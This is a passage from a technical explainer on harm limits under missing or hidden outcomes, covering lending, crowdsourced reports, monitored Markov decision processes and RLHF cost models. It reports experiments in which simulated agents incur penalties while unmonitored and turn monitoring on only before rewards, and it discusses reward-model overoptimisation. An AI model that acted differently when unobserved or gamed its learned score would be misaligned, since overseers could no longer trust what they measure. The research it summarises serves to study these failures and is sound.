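Outcomes can also be missing because harm happened and nobody recorded it. This has the opposite effect on a harm limit.

When a lender refuses a group, the number of outcomes it has seen from that group, $n$, stops growing. The margin for uncertainty stays wide, so the lender can't certify loans to the group as safe and keeps refusing them. The lender could end this cycle at any time by making some loans, but there are other kinds of harm that no action can reveal.

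Each unrecorded harm still adds to $n$ but counts as a harmless outcome, so the average recorded harm falls and the margin shrinks. Taking the action more often therefore makes the false certificate of safety look stronger.

City governments face this second problem when they rely on residents to report damage. From reports alone, a city cannot tell an unreported flood from no flood. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) estimates that New York residents were more likely to report a street flood in neighbourhoods with more white residents and more homeowners, so a city that responds only to reports will neglect other neighbourhoods.

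### A 3% limit that only looks satisfied

Suppose a treatment harms 2% of a large group and 20% of a small one. The records include all the harm in the large group but only a tenth of it in the small group.

| | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People treated | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| People harmed | 1,800 (2%) | 2,000 (20%) | 3,800 (3.8%) |
| Harm on record | 1,800 (2%) | 200 (2%) | 2,000 (2.0%) |

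The true average harm is 3.8%, above the 3% limit, but the recorded average is 2.0%. With 100,000 outcomes, the simple 95% margin is about 0.4 percentage points, so the upper bound is 2.4% and the treatment wrongly passes. With 10,000 outcomes in the same proportions, the margin would be 1.4 points and the upper bound 3.4%, so the treatment would correctly fail.

Setting a separate limit for each group would not solve the problem, because both groups have a recorded rate of 2%. The small group would fail a 3% limit at first, because the margin of error with 10,000 outcomes is too wide, but it would pass once it had about 18,400.

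A limit per group works only if someone knows each group's *recording rate*, the share of its harm that gets into the records. If $\hat c_g$ is the recorded rate for group $g$, $m_g$ its margin and $q_g$ its recording rate, the correct check is

$$\frac{\hat c_g+m_g}{q_g}\le d .$$

For the small group, even without a margin, the left side is 2% divided by 0.1, or 20%. Someone who wrongly believed that half the harm was recorded would get 4%. The group meets a 3% limit only if the records contain at least two-thirds of its harm, so a reliable lower bound on the recording rate would be enough to decide whether it does.

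Limits for each group are still worth having when the records are good. Even with complete records, the treatment would pass a 5% limit on average harm while harming one in five people in the small group. The danger is greater if a model treats a vulnerable minority differently from everyone else.

### Estimating what the records miss

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) look for groups that file more than their share of harm reports. To infer risk from these reports, they have to assume a limit on how much more readily any group reports harm than the population as a whole. Suppose no group files more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm, and one group files 1.75 times as many reports as its population share would predict. That group's true risk must then be at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

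This protects against false alarms from groups that report a lot, but it doesn't help a group that reports too little. The small group in the table is 10% of the population and files 10% of the reports, so the test doesn't flag it, even though the group's risk is 5.3 times the average. If investigators knew that the group files only about a fifth as many reports per harm as average, they could detect the problem with the same formula. But Dai and colleagues acknowledge that investigators can't get reporting rates from reports alone.

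Other evidence can sometimes help distinguish an unreported incident from no incident. Agostini and colleagues describe earlier researchers who estimated reporting rates from duplicate reports of the same incident, or visited neighbourhoods to check conditions. Their own method relies on floods affecting adjacent areas. Suppose residents report 30% of floods and never report false ones. If conditions in neighbouring areas imply an 80% chance of a flood, the chance is still 74% after nobody reports one. If they imply only a 5% chance, it falls to under 4%.

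The method predicted later flood reports better than the alternatives did. This is a limited test, because a place where nobody ever reports a flood counts as dry in the later data too. Agostini and colleagues also tested the method on simulated floods, where they knew which places had flooded, and it again did better.

Comparing two groups can be easier than measuring either one. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) shows how to estimate the ratio between two groups' rates of an underreported condition, even when neither rate is known. The method assumes that people with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition in both groups. A harm limit applies to the rate itself, so the ratio alone can't show whether a group meets it. But if one group's records are complete, the other group's rate can be calculated. For example, if a large group has complete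 records and a rate of 2%, and the condition is ten times as common in a small group, the small group's rate is 20%.

Recording rates can also change. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) studies late reporting in healthcare data and finds that the amount of missing data differs between groups at different times. These delays could improve a provider's audit result, whether or not the provider intends it.

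The most direct solution is to contact a random sample of people, whether or not they have reported anything. Among 500 people from the small group, about 100 would turn out to have been harmed, compared with about 10 in the records. This assumes that people recognise the harm and are willing to talk about it, but it exposes nobody to anything new.

### Lending in order to learn

Following up refused applicants doesn't show whether they would have repaid, because they have no loans to repay, so somebody has to lend to them. Kilbertus and colleagues show that a lender can learn the best rule if it gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval. If it approves one in 20 of the people it would otherwise refuse, each of those loans counts 20 times in its estimates, because it also represents 19 similar people who were refused.

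The chance of approving a refused applicant can be small, but then learning takes a long time. If a lender approves 1% of refused applicants at random, and the wrongly refused group makes up 1% of all refused applicants, the lender makes on average one loan to that group for every 10,000 refusals.

Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, aim the exploration at the groups with the least data and limit its cost in each round. Let $\alpha$ be the highest share of approvals that may go bad, and let $\alpha_0$ be the highest share that goes bad among the $N$ approvals based on good data. Leaving out a small allowance for estimation error, the lender may then make

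$$N\,\frac{\alpha-\alpha_0}{1-\alpha}$$

exploratory loans. With 1,000 ordinary loans, $\alpha$ = 15% and $\alpha_0$ = 7.5%, this comes to 88. Even if all 88 borrowers default, there are 75 + 88 = 163 defaults among 1,088 loans, which is 15%. The lender can therefore respect its limit while knowing nothing about the people it is exploring, just as a cautious bandit can try an untested arm in a small share of rounds.

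Keswani and colleagues tested this on data about 251,000 Californians, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for repayment. The lender that explored earned $74,100 per round, compared with $75,700 for an ideal lender that had seen everyone's outcome. A fairness-constrained lender that didn't explore earned $71,100, but the standard errors are too large to show that exploring raised revenue. Approval rates for qualified Black and white applicants differed by 6 percentage points with exploration and 11 without, again with a lot of variation between runs.

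### When a lender should give up

Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, worked out the best policy for the simplest version of the problem. All applicants are alike, and nobody knows what share of them would repay. A repaid loan earns $1-c$, a default costs $c$ and a refusal earns nothing. Later earnings count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per applicant. If $\hat p$ is the estimated repayment rate after $n$ outcomes, the value of the best policy is

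$$V(n,\hat p)=\max\big\{\hat p-c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(\text{next estimate})],\ 0\big\}.$$

The first term inside the braces is the value of making another loan, including what the lender learns from it. The zero is the value of stopping. The lender learns nothing from a refusal, so if it has reason to stop today, it will have the same reason tomorrow and will never lend again. Wei proves that the required repayment rate starts low and rises towards $c$ as the lender sees more outcomes. Early loans are worth making at an expected loss because the information can still change many later decisions.

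Suppose $c$ = 0.8, $\gamma$ = 0.99, and a group is equally likely to repay 90% or 60% of its loans. The lender expects to lose 0.05 on the first loan but should still make it, because lending to a 90% group is worth 10 in the long run. Under the optimal policy, the lender stops if two of the first three borrowers default. A 60% group gets about nine loans on average before the lender stops. The lender also permanently stops lending to about one in fifteen 90% groups.

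So even a lender that explores optimally sometimes falls into the trap, because finding the last few good groups costs it more than they are worth. Wei also considers a lender that cares equally about all future loans and maximises its average reward over an infinite future. That lender should always keep some chance of approval, whatever it has seen, because any finite loss becomes negligible in that average.

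### Filling in the missing outcomes

A newer method predicts the outcomes that the lender can't see. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study decisions that change people over time, such as loans that raise a borrower's credit score after repayment and lower it after a default. They aim to keep the *disparity* between two groups within 5 percentage points at every step. In lending, disparity is the difference between the groups in the chance that someone who would repay gets a loan. A lender that calculates this from approved applicants alone always gets zero, because everyone in its data got a loan.

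Their method, SELLF, trains a model to predict repayment and uses the predictions for refused applicants. To see how errors in the predictions matter, take a simpler disparity, the difference between the groups in the share of people who would repay. The estimate $\tilde\Delta$ is related to the true value $\Delta$ by

$$\tilde\Delta=\Delta+(r_1\epsilon_1-r_0\epsilon_0),$$

where $r_i$ is the share of group $i$ that the lender refuses and $\epsilon_i$ is the average prediction error for those people. If the model overestimates repayment by 10 points in both groups, and the lender refuses 60% of one and 20% of the other, the estimate is off by 6 − 2 = 4 points. An equally inaccurate model can therefore still hide a difference between the groups.

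Nobody can measure $\epsilon_i$ directly, so SELLF estimates it from applicants the lender has accepted, giving more weight to those who resemble refused applicants. It then adds a confidence bound, which is wider when accepted and refused applicants are less alike. If the estimated disparity and the possible error are each at most 2.5 points, the true disparity is at most 5 points. SELLF also penalises policies that make accepted and refused applicants too different, so it keeps accepting some doubtful applicants.

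Valdrighi and colleagues tested it in three simulations based on real data: lending with American credit scores, bail with the records of American defendants, and admission to a preparatory course with results from a Brazilian school exam. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money. They measured disparity in the bail test as the difference in how often decisions were correct, and in the school test as the difference in the share of students who would pass.

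| Test | Measure | SELLF | Agent that sees every label | Agent that ignores fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Disparity | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| | Money | 1,246 | 1,157 | 1,625 |
| Bail | Disparity | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| | Money | 991 | 920 | 999 |
| School | Disparity | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| | Money | 1,132 | 1,069 | 1,220 |

SELLF did at least as well as the agent that saw every label, but that agent used a different algorithm, so its score isn't the best possible with full information. The lending result is the most impressive. In the school test every method missed the 5-point target, and in the bail test no method made money. One competitor finished the bail test with exactly 1,000 every time, which is what an agent would get by jailing everyone.

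SELLF uses the confidence bound as a penalty with an adjustable weight, so the tests don't show that the guarantee held. It also trained on 500,000 simulated decisions, and a real lender would have to make that many decisions about real people. Keeping the disparity between groups small also doesn't limit harm, since a lender could do so by harming both groups equally.

The theory behind SELLF requires that everyone the lender might refuse has had some chance of acceptance in the past, which isn't true under a fixed cutoff. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, October 2026) addresses that case. It first gives an example in which every applicant would repay, but the lender starts by accepting only a tenth of them. Because all of those accepted repay, the lender becomes more confident in its model when it retrains and keeps refusing the rest.

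Valdrighi and colleagues propose planning for the worst case. Suppose applicants with a score of 650 repay 80% of the time, and the repayment rate changes by at most 0.2 percentage points per point of score. Applicants with a score of 600 must then repay between 70% and 90% of the time, even if the lender has never accepted one. But the lender can't learn the figure of 0.2 from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, they estimated the equivalent figure by accepting a few applicants at random, which is itself exploration. When they deliberately set it at half its true value, the results were closer to the ideal, so good results don't show that the figure is right.

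### Who pays for exploration

A random approval can hurt the person who receives it. Chien and colleagues point out that a borrower who defaults may be unable to get another loan for years, and that borrowers may take an offer as a sign that the lender expects them to manage the debt. A lender that approves the lowest-rated applicants more often can find a wrongly refused group sooner, but those applicants then bear most of the risk. The lender also knows least about them, often because earlier lenders refused people like them.

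Refusing applicants also harms them, but the harm limit doesn't count that harm. Wei, like Kilbertus and colleagues, gives a refusal a value of zero because nobody can observe how much it harmed the applicant. A lender that counts only defaults as harm can meet any limit by refusing everyone. Chien and colleagues cite an estimate that about 26 million Americans can't get credit without a credit history and can't build a history without credit.

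The case for exploratory loans seems stronger than the case against them when there is a fair chance that the refusals are wrong. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people from one group each year and makes 100 exploratory loans. If the group's true default rate is 10%, ten borrowers default, and the 9,000 people a year who would repay can then get loans. If the rate is 40%, forty borrowers default and nobody gains. The borrowers who default bear the cost while other people benefit, but the lender can take on much of that cost by forgiving the debts or keeping the defaults off credit records.

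A lender can rely less on luck by offering *recourse*, which means telling refused applicants what they would have to change to get approved. In the main simulation by Chien and colleagues, this raised the shut-out group's approval rate from zero to 41.6%, compared with 14.6% when the lender approved 1% of refused applicants at random. But they assumed that everyone would make the recommended changes. Recourse also fails if people can't change enough to qualify, and in one scenario the changes made applicants more likely to default.

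The case for exploring is much weaker for bail, because a released defendant may injure someone who never agreed to the risk. Kilbertus and colleagues call releasing defendants by coin flip unethical, and Chien and colleagues note that it might violate the constitutional right to equal treatment. Exploration is also hard to justify where harm goes unrecorded. If the records miss nine-tenths of the harm to a group, treating more of its members mostly adds to the harm, so the records have to improve before exploration begins.

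## Agents that cannot see some of their results

A lender can learn about the people it would normally refuse by lending to a few of them, but some harm can't be observed whatever the learner does. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives a model that covers both situations. In its example, a household robot learns from its owner's reactions. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it gets no reaction to learn from, even though the spill is just as harmful.

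### An environment and a monitor

The model has two parts. The *environment* is an ordinary Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward $r^e$. The *monitor* determines whether the agent sees that reward. It has its own states (such as whether the owner is home), its own actions (such as the robot asking someone to watch) and its own reward $r^m$, which is often a penalty for measuring. After each action the agent sees $r^m$ and either the true $r^e$ or a blank, written $\bot$. The agent's goal is to maximise the expected total of $r^e+r^m$, including rewards it does not see.

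It is hard to decide how the robot should treat rewards it doesn't see. Suppose it moves between three rooms. Going from B to A loses 10 and coming back earns 2, while going from B to C loses 1 and coming back earns 1. Asking to be watched carries no penalty. If the robot records unseen rewards as zero, it can make the round trip to A appear to earn 2, when it actually loses 8, by asking to be watched only on the way back.

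Parisi and colleagues saw the same thing in a small simulated grid. An agent that counted hidden results as zero walked through cells with a penalty of 10 while unmonitored. It turned on monitoring, which reduced its reward, only when it was about to collect something good. An agent that discarded hidden results learned to act only while monitored. The agent that succeeded used a *reward model*, a table of the average reward it had seen for each action in each state, and used that average whenever the result was hidden. It learned to avoid the penalties and to stop turning on monitoring.

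### Rare, hidden and never seen

A *rare* reward is nearly always zero, but the agent sees it every time, so each zero gives the agent information. A *hidden* reward is visible only if the agent does something to reveal it, such as switching on a sensor. A *never-observable* reward cannot be seen whatever the agent does.

In this framework, a problem is *solvable* if one policy is best in every world that could have produced the same data. Rewards the agent can never observe make a problem unsolvable only if they could change which policy is best. For example, if one action's hidden reward can't be above 0 and another action reliably earns 1, the agent doesn't need to see the hidden reward to choose between them.

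Parisi and colleagues prove that an agent with a reward model learns the best policy, given unlimited exploration, under three conditions. The agent can get from any state to any other, it can see each reward in at least some circumstances, and the monitor never shows a false reward. The first condition excludes irreversible harm, since a robot that breaks by falling down the stairs can't return to its earlier state.

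The proof also needs a condition that the paper doesn't list: whether a result is hidden must not depend on what the result is. Suppose an action earns 1 in 90% of tries and loses 10 in the other 10%, and the monitor hides half of the losses. The agent sees a gain in 90% of tries, a loss in 5% and a blank in 5%. It would see the same if the action lost 10 in only 5% of tries and the monitor hid gains in another 5%. The true average is −0.1 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. If a safe alternative earns 0.2, it is the better choice in the first case but not in the second, and no algorithm can tell the two cases apart, although both meet all three conditions. This problem doesn't arise if an action in a given state always earns the same reward. But harm usually varies more than that, and the harmful results may well be the ones that go unrecorded.

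### Why an optimist never pays to look

Optimistic learners assume the best about an untried action and count on its result to correct them. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this fails when an agent must give up some reward to see a result. In its example, an agent stands in a corridor with a small coin nearby on the left and a large coin far away on the right. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, and pushing the button reduces its reward.

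Suppose one coin is worth 0.1 and is one step away, the other is worth 1 and is six steps away, the button carries a penalty of 0.2, and a reward loses 1% of its value for each step. The optimistic agent starts by assuming that both coins are worth 1.

| Plan | Value the agent expects | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Go right | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Push the button, then go left | 0.79 | −0.10 |
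| Push the button, then go right | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The agent goes left and sees nothing, so its estimate doesn't change and it keeps going left forever. If it pushed the button once before going left, it would find out that the coin is worth 0.1, and from then on it would go right and gain 0.84 on every trip. But pushing the button makes every plan look 0.2 worse, however optimistic the agent is about the coins, so the agent never pushes it. Thompson sampling, which Spotify's podcast learner uses, fails in the same way, because pushing the button lowers the reward in every world the agent might draw.

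Parisi and colleagues fix this by separating exploration from reward. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. If the smallest count $N$ is too low for the number of steps $t$ so far ($\ln t/N$ is above a threshold), the agent heads for the least-tried state and action, regardless of the reward it expects there. In simulations with several kinds of monitor, this was the only method that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs.

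This method would work very badly under a harm limit. With a threshold of 0.01, an agent that has taken a million steps keeps exploring until it has tried every action in every state nearly 1,400 times, including actions it has already identified as harmful.

### Preparing for the worst

No amount of exploration helps with a never-observable reward. For these cases Parisi and colleagues suggest choosing the policy that does best in the worst world consistent with the data:

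$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{m'\in I(m)}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t-1}(r^e_t+r^m_t)\ \Big|\ \pi,m'\Big].$$

Here $I(m)$ is the set of worlds that the agent can't distinguish from the real one, $m$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A policy that solves this is *minimax-optimal*. In practice, the agent assigns the lowest possible value to each reward it can never observe, then plans as usual.

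*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that can go up to some gold, right to a snake, or left to something it will never see, which is either another snake or a treasure. The minimax-optimal choice is the gold. If the gold is worth 0.1, the treasure 1 and the snake −10, an agent that maximised its average reward would go left if the chance of treasure were above about 92%. But the agent cannot learn that chance from any data.

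### Deciding when to stop looking

An agent doesn't know at the start which results it will never be able to see. If it becomes pessimistic too early, it gives up on results that it could have seen if it had kept trying. If it stays optimistic, it keeps going back for results that it can never see. Kazemipour and colleagues propose an algorithm that switches between two kinds of episode.

In an *observe* episode, the agent goes wherever it has the best chance of seeing a reward it has never seen. After $n$ tries that all gave blanks, it takes the chance of seeing the reward on the next try to be at most

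$$1-e^{-b/n},$$

where $b$ sets the level of confidence. With $b=3$ this is about $3/n$, the rule of three again, applied to the chance of seeing a result instead of the chance of harm. In an *optimise* episode, the agent is optimistic about rewards it has seen at least once and assumes the worst about all others.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of minimax-optimal in all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring logarithms, that number is of order

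$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho},$$

for $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and episodes of at most $H$ steps. The new quantity is $\rho$, the smallest chance of seeing any reward that can be seen at all. If a sensor works one time in twenty, the bound is twenty times as large as with a perfect sensor. They also show, for a simpler bandit problem, that this dependence on $\rho$ is essentially unavoidable. The bound is far too loose to plan with, since the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ alone is ten billion at the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments.

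The main test is a grid called Bottleneck, where gold is worth 0.1, a treasure is worth 1, and snakes carry a penalty of 10. Some cells also carry a penalty of 10 that the agent can never see. For the other cells, a button turns on monitoring, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. The new algorithm learned the minimax-optimal policy both when monitoring always worked and when it worked 5% of the time. In the 5% case, it needed about 30% fewer steps if it knew in advance how the monitor behaved. It beat the count-based method on 43 of the 48 benchmarks from the earlier work and matched it on the other five.

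In Bottleneck, the agent using the count-based method kept entering the cells with hidden penalties. Its reward estimates started as random values between −0.1 and 0.1, and it never received the observations needed to correct the estimates for those cells. When Kazemipour and colleagues set the initial estimates to −10 instead, this agent also learned to avoid them. The agent's estimate of a reward it can never observe therefore stays at whatever initial value its designer chose. In this test, the pessimistic value happened to match the hidden cells' true reward exactly.

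The algorithm is still unsafe while it learns. In an observe episode, the agent maximises a score that leaves out the environment's rewards, so it would cross a cell that it knows has a reward of −10 for the chance of seeing something new. With the published settings, almost all of the first 1,460 or so episodes are observe episodes. The agent can also lose a lot of reward finding out that a blank is permanent. It needs 59 blanks in a row to be 95% sure that a cell isn't one that shows its result 5% of the time, and in Bottleneck those 59 visits give a total reward of −590.

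### Guessing from what the agent has seen

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the table of average rewards with a neural network, which can guess unseen rewards from those seen in similar situations. Their simulated robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for overwatering, but sees these rewards only in the left half of a room. It learned to water the plants properly in both halves because the two halves were alike. The problem is still formally unsolvable, since the data don't rule out a world in which the plants on the right should stay dry.

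Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti in the right half, where watering one carries a penalty of 1 that the robot never sees. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants. To measure such errors, they divide the network's average squared error on hidden rewards by its error on visible ones. The ratio was 1.004 with plants alone and over two billion with the cacti. The second ratio is so large mainly because the network was almost perfect on the visible rewards, so checking its accuracy on those would not have revealed the problem. Calculating the ratio requires knowing the hidden rewards, which is possible in a simulation but not in a real house.

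A more cautious version trains 500 networks from different random starting points. To choose a policy, it repeatedly draws ten of them and plans for the most pessimistic one. In this test, the visible half contained both plants and cacti, and the hidden half also contained new kinds of plant. The ordinary robot watered one new kind about four times per episode, though the number varied widely between runs. The cautious robot watered it about a fifth as often, and watered the familiar plants slightly more.

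Relying on the most pessimistic network helps only where the networks disagree. All 500 learned from the same visible rewards, so their disagreement depends on how each one happens to extrapolate. The plant that the ordinary robot overwatered had a numerical code exactly opposite to the code for a cactus, which probably made it look like an especially good plant. If all 500 made that mistake, the most pessimistic one would too.

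### From hidden rewards to hidden harm

These theorems and experiments concern rewards, but a monitor could also hide constraint costs. In practice, costs are as "rarely observable" as rewards, according to *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025). Applying the idea to harm limits is still an inference, because the proofs above don't establish that any harm limit holds.

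When an agent maximises reward, pessimism about results it cannot see affects its choice only by changing how the options compare. If every option has the same amount of hidden downside, the agent still picks the one with the best visible result. But a harm limit is an absolute number, so assuming the same hidden harm for every option can put all of them over the limit.

Suppose the limit on harm is 0.2. A new action does 0.05 visible harm on average, and after 740 outcomes the usual margin for chance is another 0.05. The action may also do up to 0.9 hidden harm.

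| Assumed hidden harm | Upper bound on total harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | Passes, whatever the truth |
| At most 0.08 | 0.18 | Passes, and is safe if the assumption is right |
| The worst possible, 0.90 | 1.00 | Fails, whatever the truth |

If hidden harm is assumed to be zero, the limit doesn't restrict it, and an action that did 0.9 of hidden harm would pass as easily as one that did none. Assuming the worst keeps harm within the limit, but more visible data can never get the action approved, because the upper bound on its harm stays at 0.95 even with a margin of zero. If the limit applies to each action separately, this assumption rules out every new action with that much possible hidden harm. If the limit applies to the average, and a baseline with a known harm of 0.05 is available, the learner may still play the new action in about 16% of rounds, as it could any untested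 arm, but that share barely grows with more data. Under the same worst-case assumption, a robot that may do at most 5 units of harm in 100 steps, and could do up to 1 unit per step, can take no more than five steps where nobody can measure the harm.

The worst-case rule also forbids the baseline if existing practice has effects that nobody measures, which may leave the learner with no permitted actions. People usually avoid this by assuming that long use has shown the baseline to be acceptable, even though nobody has measured the harm in question.

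To assume hidden harm somewhere between zero and the worst case, we need a bound like the 0.08 in the table. As with effects that bypass a surrogate, this bound can't be estimated from the visible data. It might come from knowledge of how the action works, or from a judgement that the new action does no more hidden harm than the old one. The robot's networks relied on a similar assumption, that the unseen half of the room was like the seen half. This assumption held for the plants but not for the cacti, and the visible rewards couldn't be used to tell the two cases apart.

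### Paying to measure harm

If some measurement can reveal the harm, paying for it is often better than repeating the action to observe more outcomes. If the learner needs to see 740 outcomes, as in the example above, and can see only 5% of them, it has to take the action about 14,800 times. At 0.05 units of harm each time, that causes 740 units of harm, compared with 37 if it measured every outcome. Better measurement would be worth buying if its cost were equivalent to less than the 703 units of harm it prevents. This assumes that the visible 5% are typical of the rest.

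In the monitored models, the best policy eventually turns the monitor off, because the rewards never change and the agent has nothing left to learn. That would be a mistake when harm can change over time, because the agent could not see a rise in harm with the monitor off. It has to keep measuring some outcomes for as long as it takes the action.

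## A learned harm score used as the limit

Developers who train chatbots also have to pay to measure harm. A language model, the program behind a chatbot, writes far more responses during training than people could read. So developers ask people to judge a sample of responses, and train a second program, called a *reward model*, to predict those judgments. The reward model scores every response, and training adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Developers can train another program in the same way to predict judgments of harm, and use its score as the constraint cost.

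### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Safe RLHF*. Their raters marked each response as safe or harmful, then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Raters could therefore judge a detailed guide to committing a crime to be more helpful than the other response but also more harmful.

The helpfulness comparisons train the reward model $R$, and the judgments of harm train a *cost model* $C$. If two responses have cost scores $C_1$ and $C_2$, the predicted chance that a rater finds the first one more harmful is

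$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C_1-C_2)}} .$$

A gap of 1 between two responses' scores means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring one is judged more harmful, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Comparisons determine only the gaps between scores. Training therefore also pushes the scores of responses marked harmful above zero and those of responses marked safe below it, so that zero marks the boundary between the two.

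Dai and colleagues wanted every response to score below zero. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]\le d .$$

Training then maximises $R-\lambda C$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. Suppose a harmful response has reward 3 and cost 2, and a refusal has reward 1 and cost −1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the harmful response scores 2 and the refusal scores 1.5, but raising $\lambda$ to 1 changes the scores to 1 and 2, so training then favours the refusal.

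"Safe RLHF" started with Alpaca-7B, a small model, and retrained it over three rounds, collecting human judgments in each. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. Raters marked 53.08% of the original model's responses as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's, and found the final model more helpful. Adjusting the multiplier during training balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of the seven fixed values tested.

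These were good results for 2023, but the harm signal was rough. Raters agreed about safety only 66.5% of the time, and a cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 86% of test responses as safe or harmful. A limit on the average score also lets safe responses offset harmful ones. If 80% of responses score −2 (safe) and 20% score +6 (harmful), the average is −0.4, which meets a limit of zero.

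### Stronger guarantees, same score

Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets its limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test at the end. They set some prompts aside before training. Afterwards, the cost model scores the new language model's responses to those prompts, and the algorithm returns the new model only if

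$$\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\ \le\ d .$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average score on $m$ prompts, $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $t$ sets the confidence level. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can keep the old model. Training uses a wider margin so that the trained model will probably pass.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that their method has at most a δ chance of returning a model whose average harm score is over the limit. The printed test leaves out the limit, $d$, so the proof as written works only for a limit of zero, but this is easy to repair. With δ = 10%, none of 30 trials returned a model over the limit. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate below about 10%, which is just enough to support the claim. In one run at each of five limits, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

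The margin in this test is small because a program does the scoring and can score many prompts. With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 5, the margin is 0.1 at 90% confidence. The theorem covers only the error from chance variation, which is the easy part to remove. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test.

Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and harmful labels, so nothing in the training ties a score of zero to the boundary between safe and harmful. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the predicted comparisons unchanged but could turn a pass into a fail.

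The scores can also be wrong about individual responses. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to words more than to meaning. It scored a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" as unsafe. A harmful response that avoids such words can pass. Their own cost model learns from safe and harmful labels instead of comparisons and agrees with human judgments about 92% of the time. They also replace the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average learned score is over the limit, and prove that a large enough penalty keeps any excess small. But this theorem, too, is about the average learned score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also depends on learned scores, but it leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against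 cost while the model writes.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do without a learned score. Their guarantee covers every policy that training runs, including the slightly altered ones it tries in order to find a direction of improvement. The method starts from a policy known to be safe. At each step, raters say whether sample responses are acceptable, and the algorithm uses their answers to estimate how far the policy is inside the limit. It subtracts a margin for uncertainty and maximises

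$$\text{helpfulness}+\eta\,\log(\text{distance inside the limit}),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the second term. The logarithm falls steeply near the limit, which pushes the policy back. The algorithm also keeps each step short enough that the policy loses at most half of its remaining distance.

In a test with a language model, the new method never exceeded the limit, while a method with a moving multiplier exceeded it at 43.5% of its training steps. The new method raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, and the other method reached 2.94. But the test used the Safe RLHF cost model to simulate the human answers. A full run of 300 steps needed up to 157 million of these answers to adjust just eight parameters, and one term in the bound on the number of answers grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters.

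| Method | What the limit applies to | Which policies the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average learned score | None |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Average learned score | The one the algorithm returns, with high probability |
| Pandit and colleagues | Average learned score | The exact solution of the training problem, up to a small excess |
| Chen and colleagues | Average harm, inferred from raters' answers | Every one run in training, with high probability |

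None of these guarantees covers harm that appears after the rating. If a rater marks a response recommending a herbal supplement as safe, and the supplement damages a user's liver three months later, neither the rating nor the score changes. Chen and colleagues also assume a known mathematical relation between raters' answers and true harm. That assumption fails if raters consistently overlook something.

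### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Encainide and flecainide show that a measure can mislead even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Goodhart's law concerns the extra error caused by optimizing the measure.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect for reward models in 2023. According to the summary in *The Veto Variable* (2026), harder optimisation kept raising the learned score, while true performance peaked and then fell. Their measure of true performance was the score from a fixed model that stood in for people.

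*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) reviews mathematical work on when this happens, including *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The measure can be written as the true goal plus an error. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, the highest-scoring options are mostly good, and optimisation keeps helping. If extreme errors are more common, the highest scores are mostly due to error, and further optimisation becomes useless or makes things worse. Mathematicians have proved this only for particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues add that nobody can find the turning point in advance, because that would require measuring the true goal.

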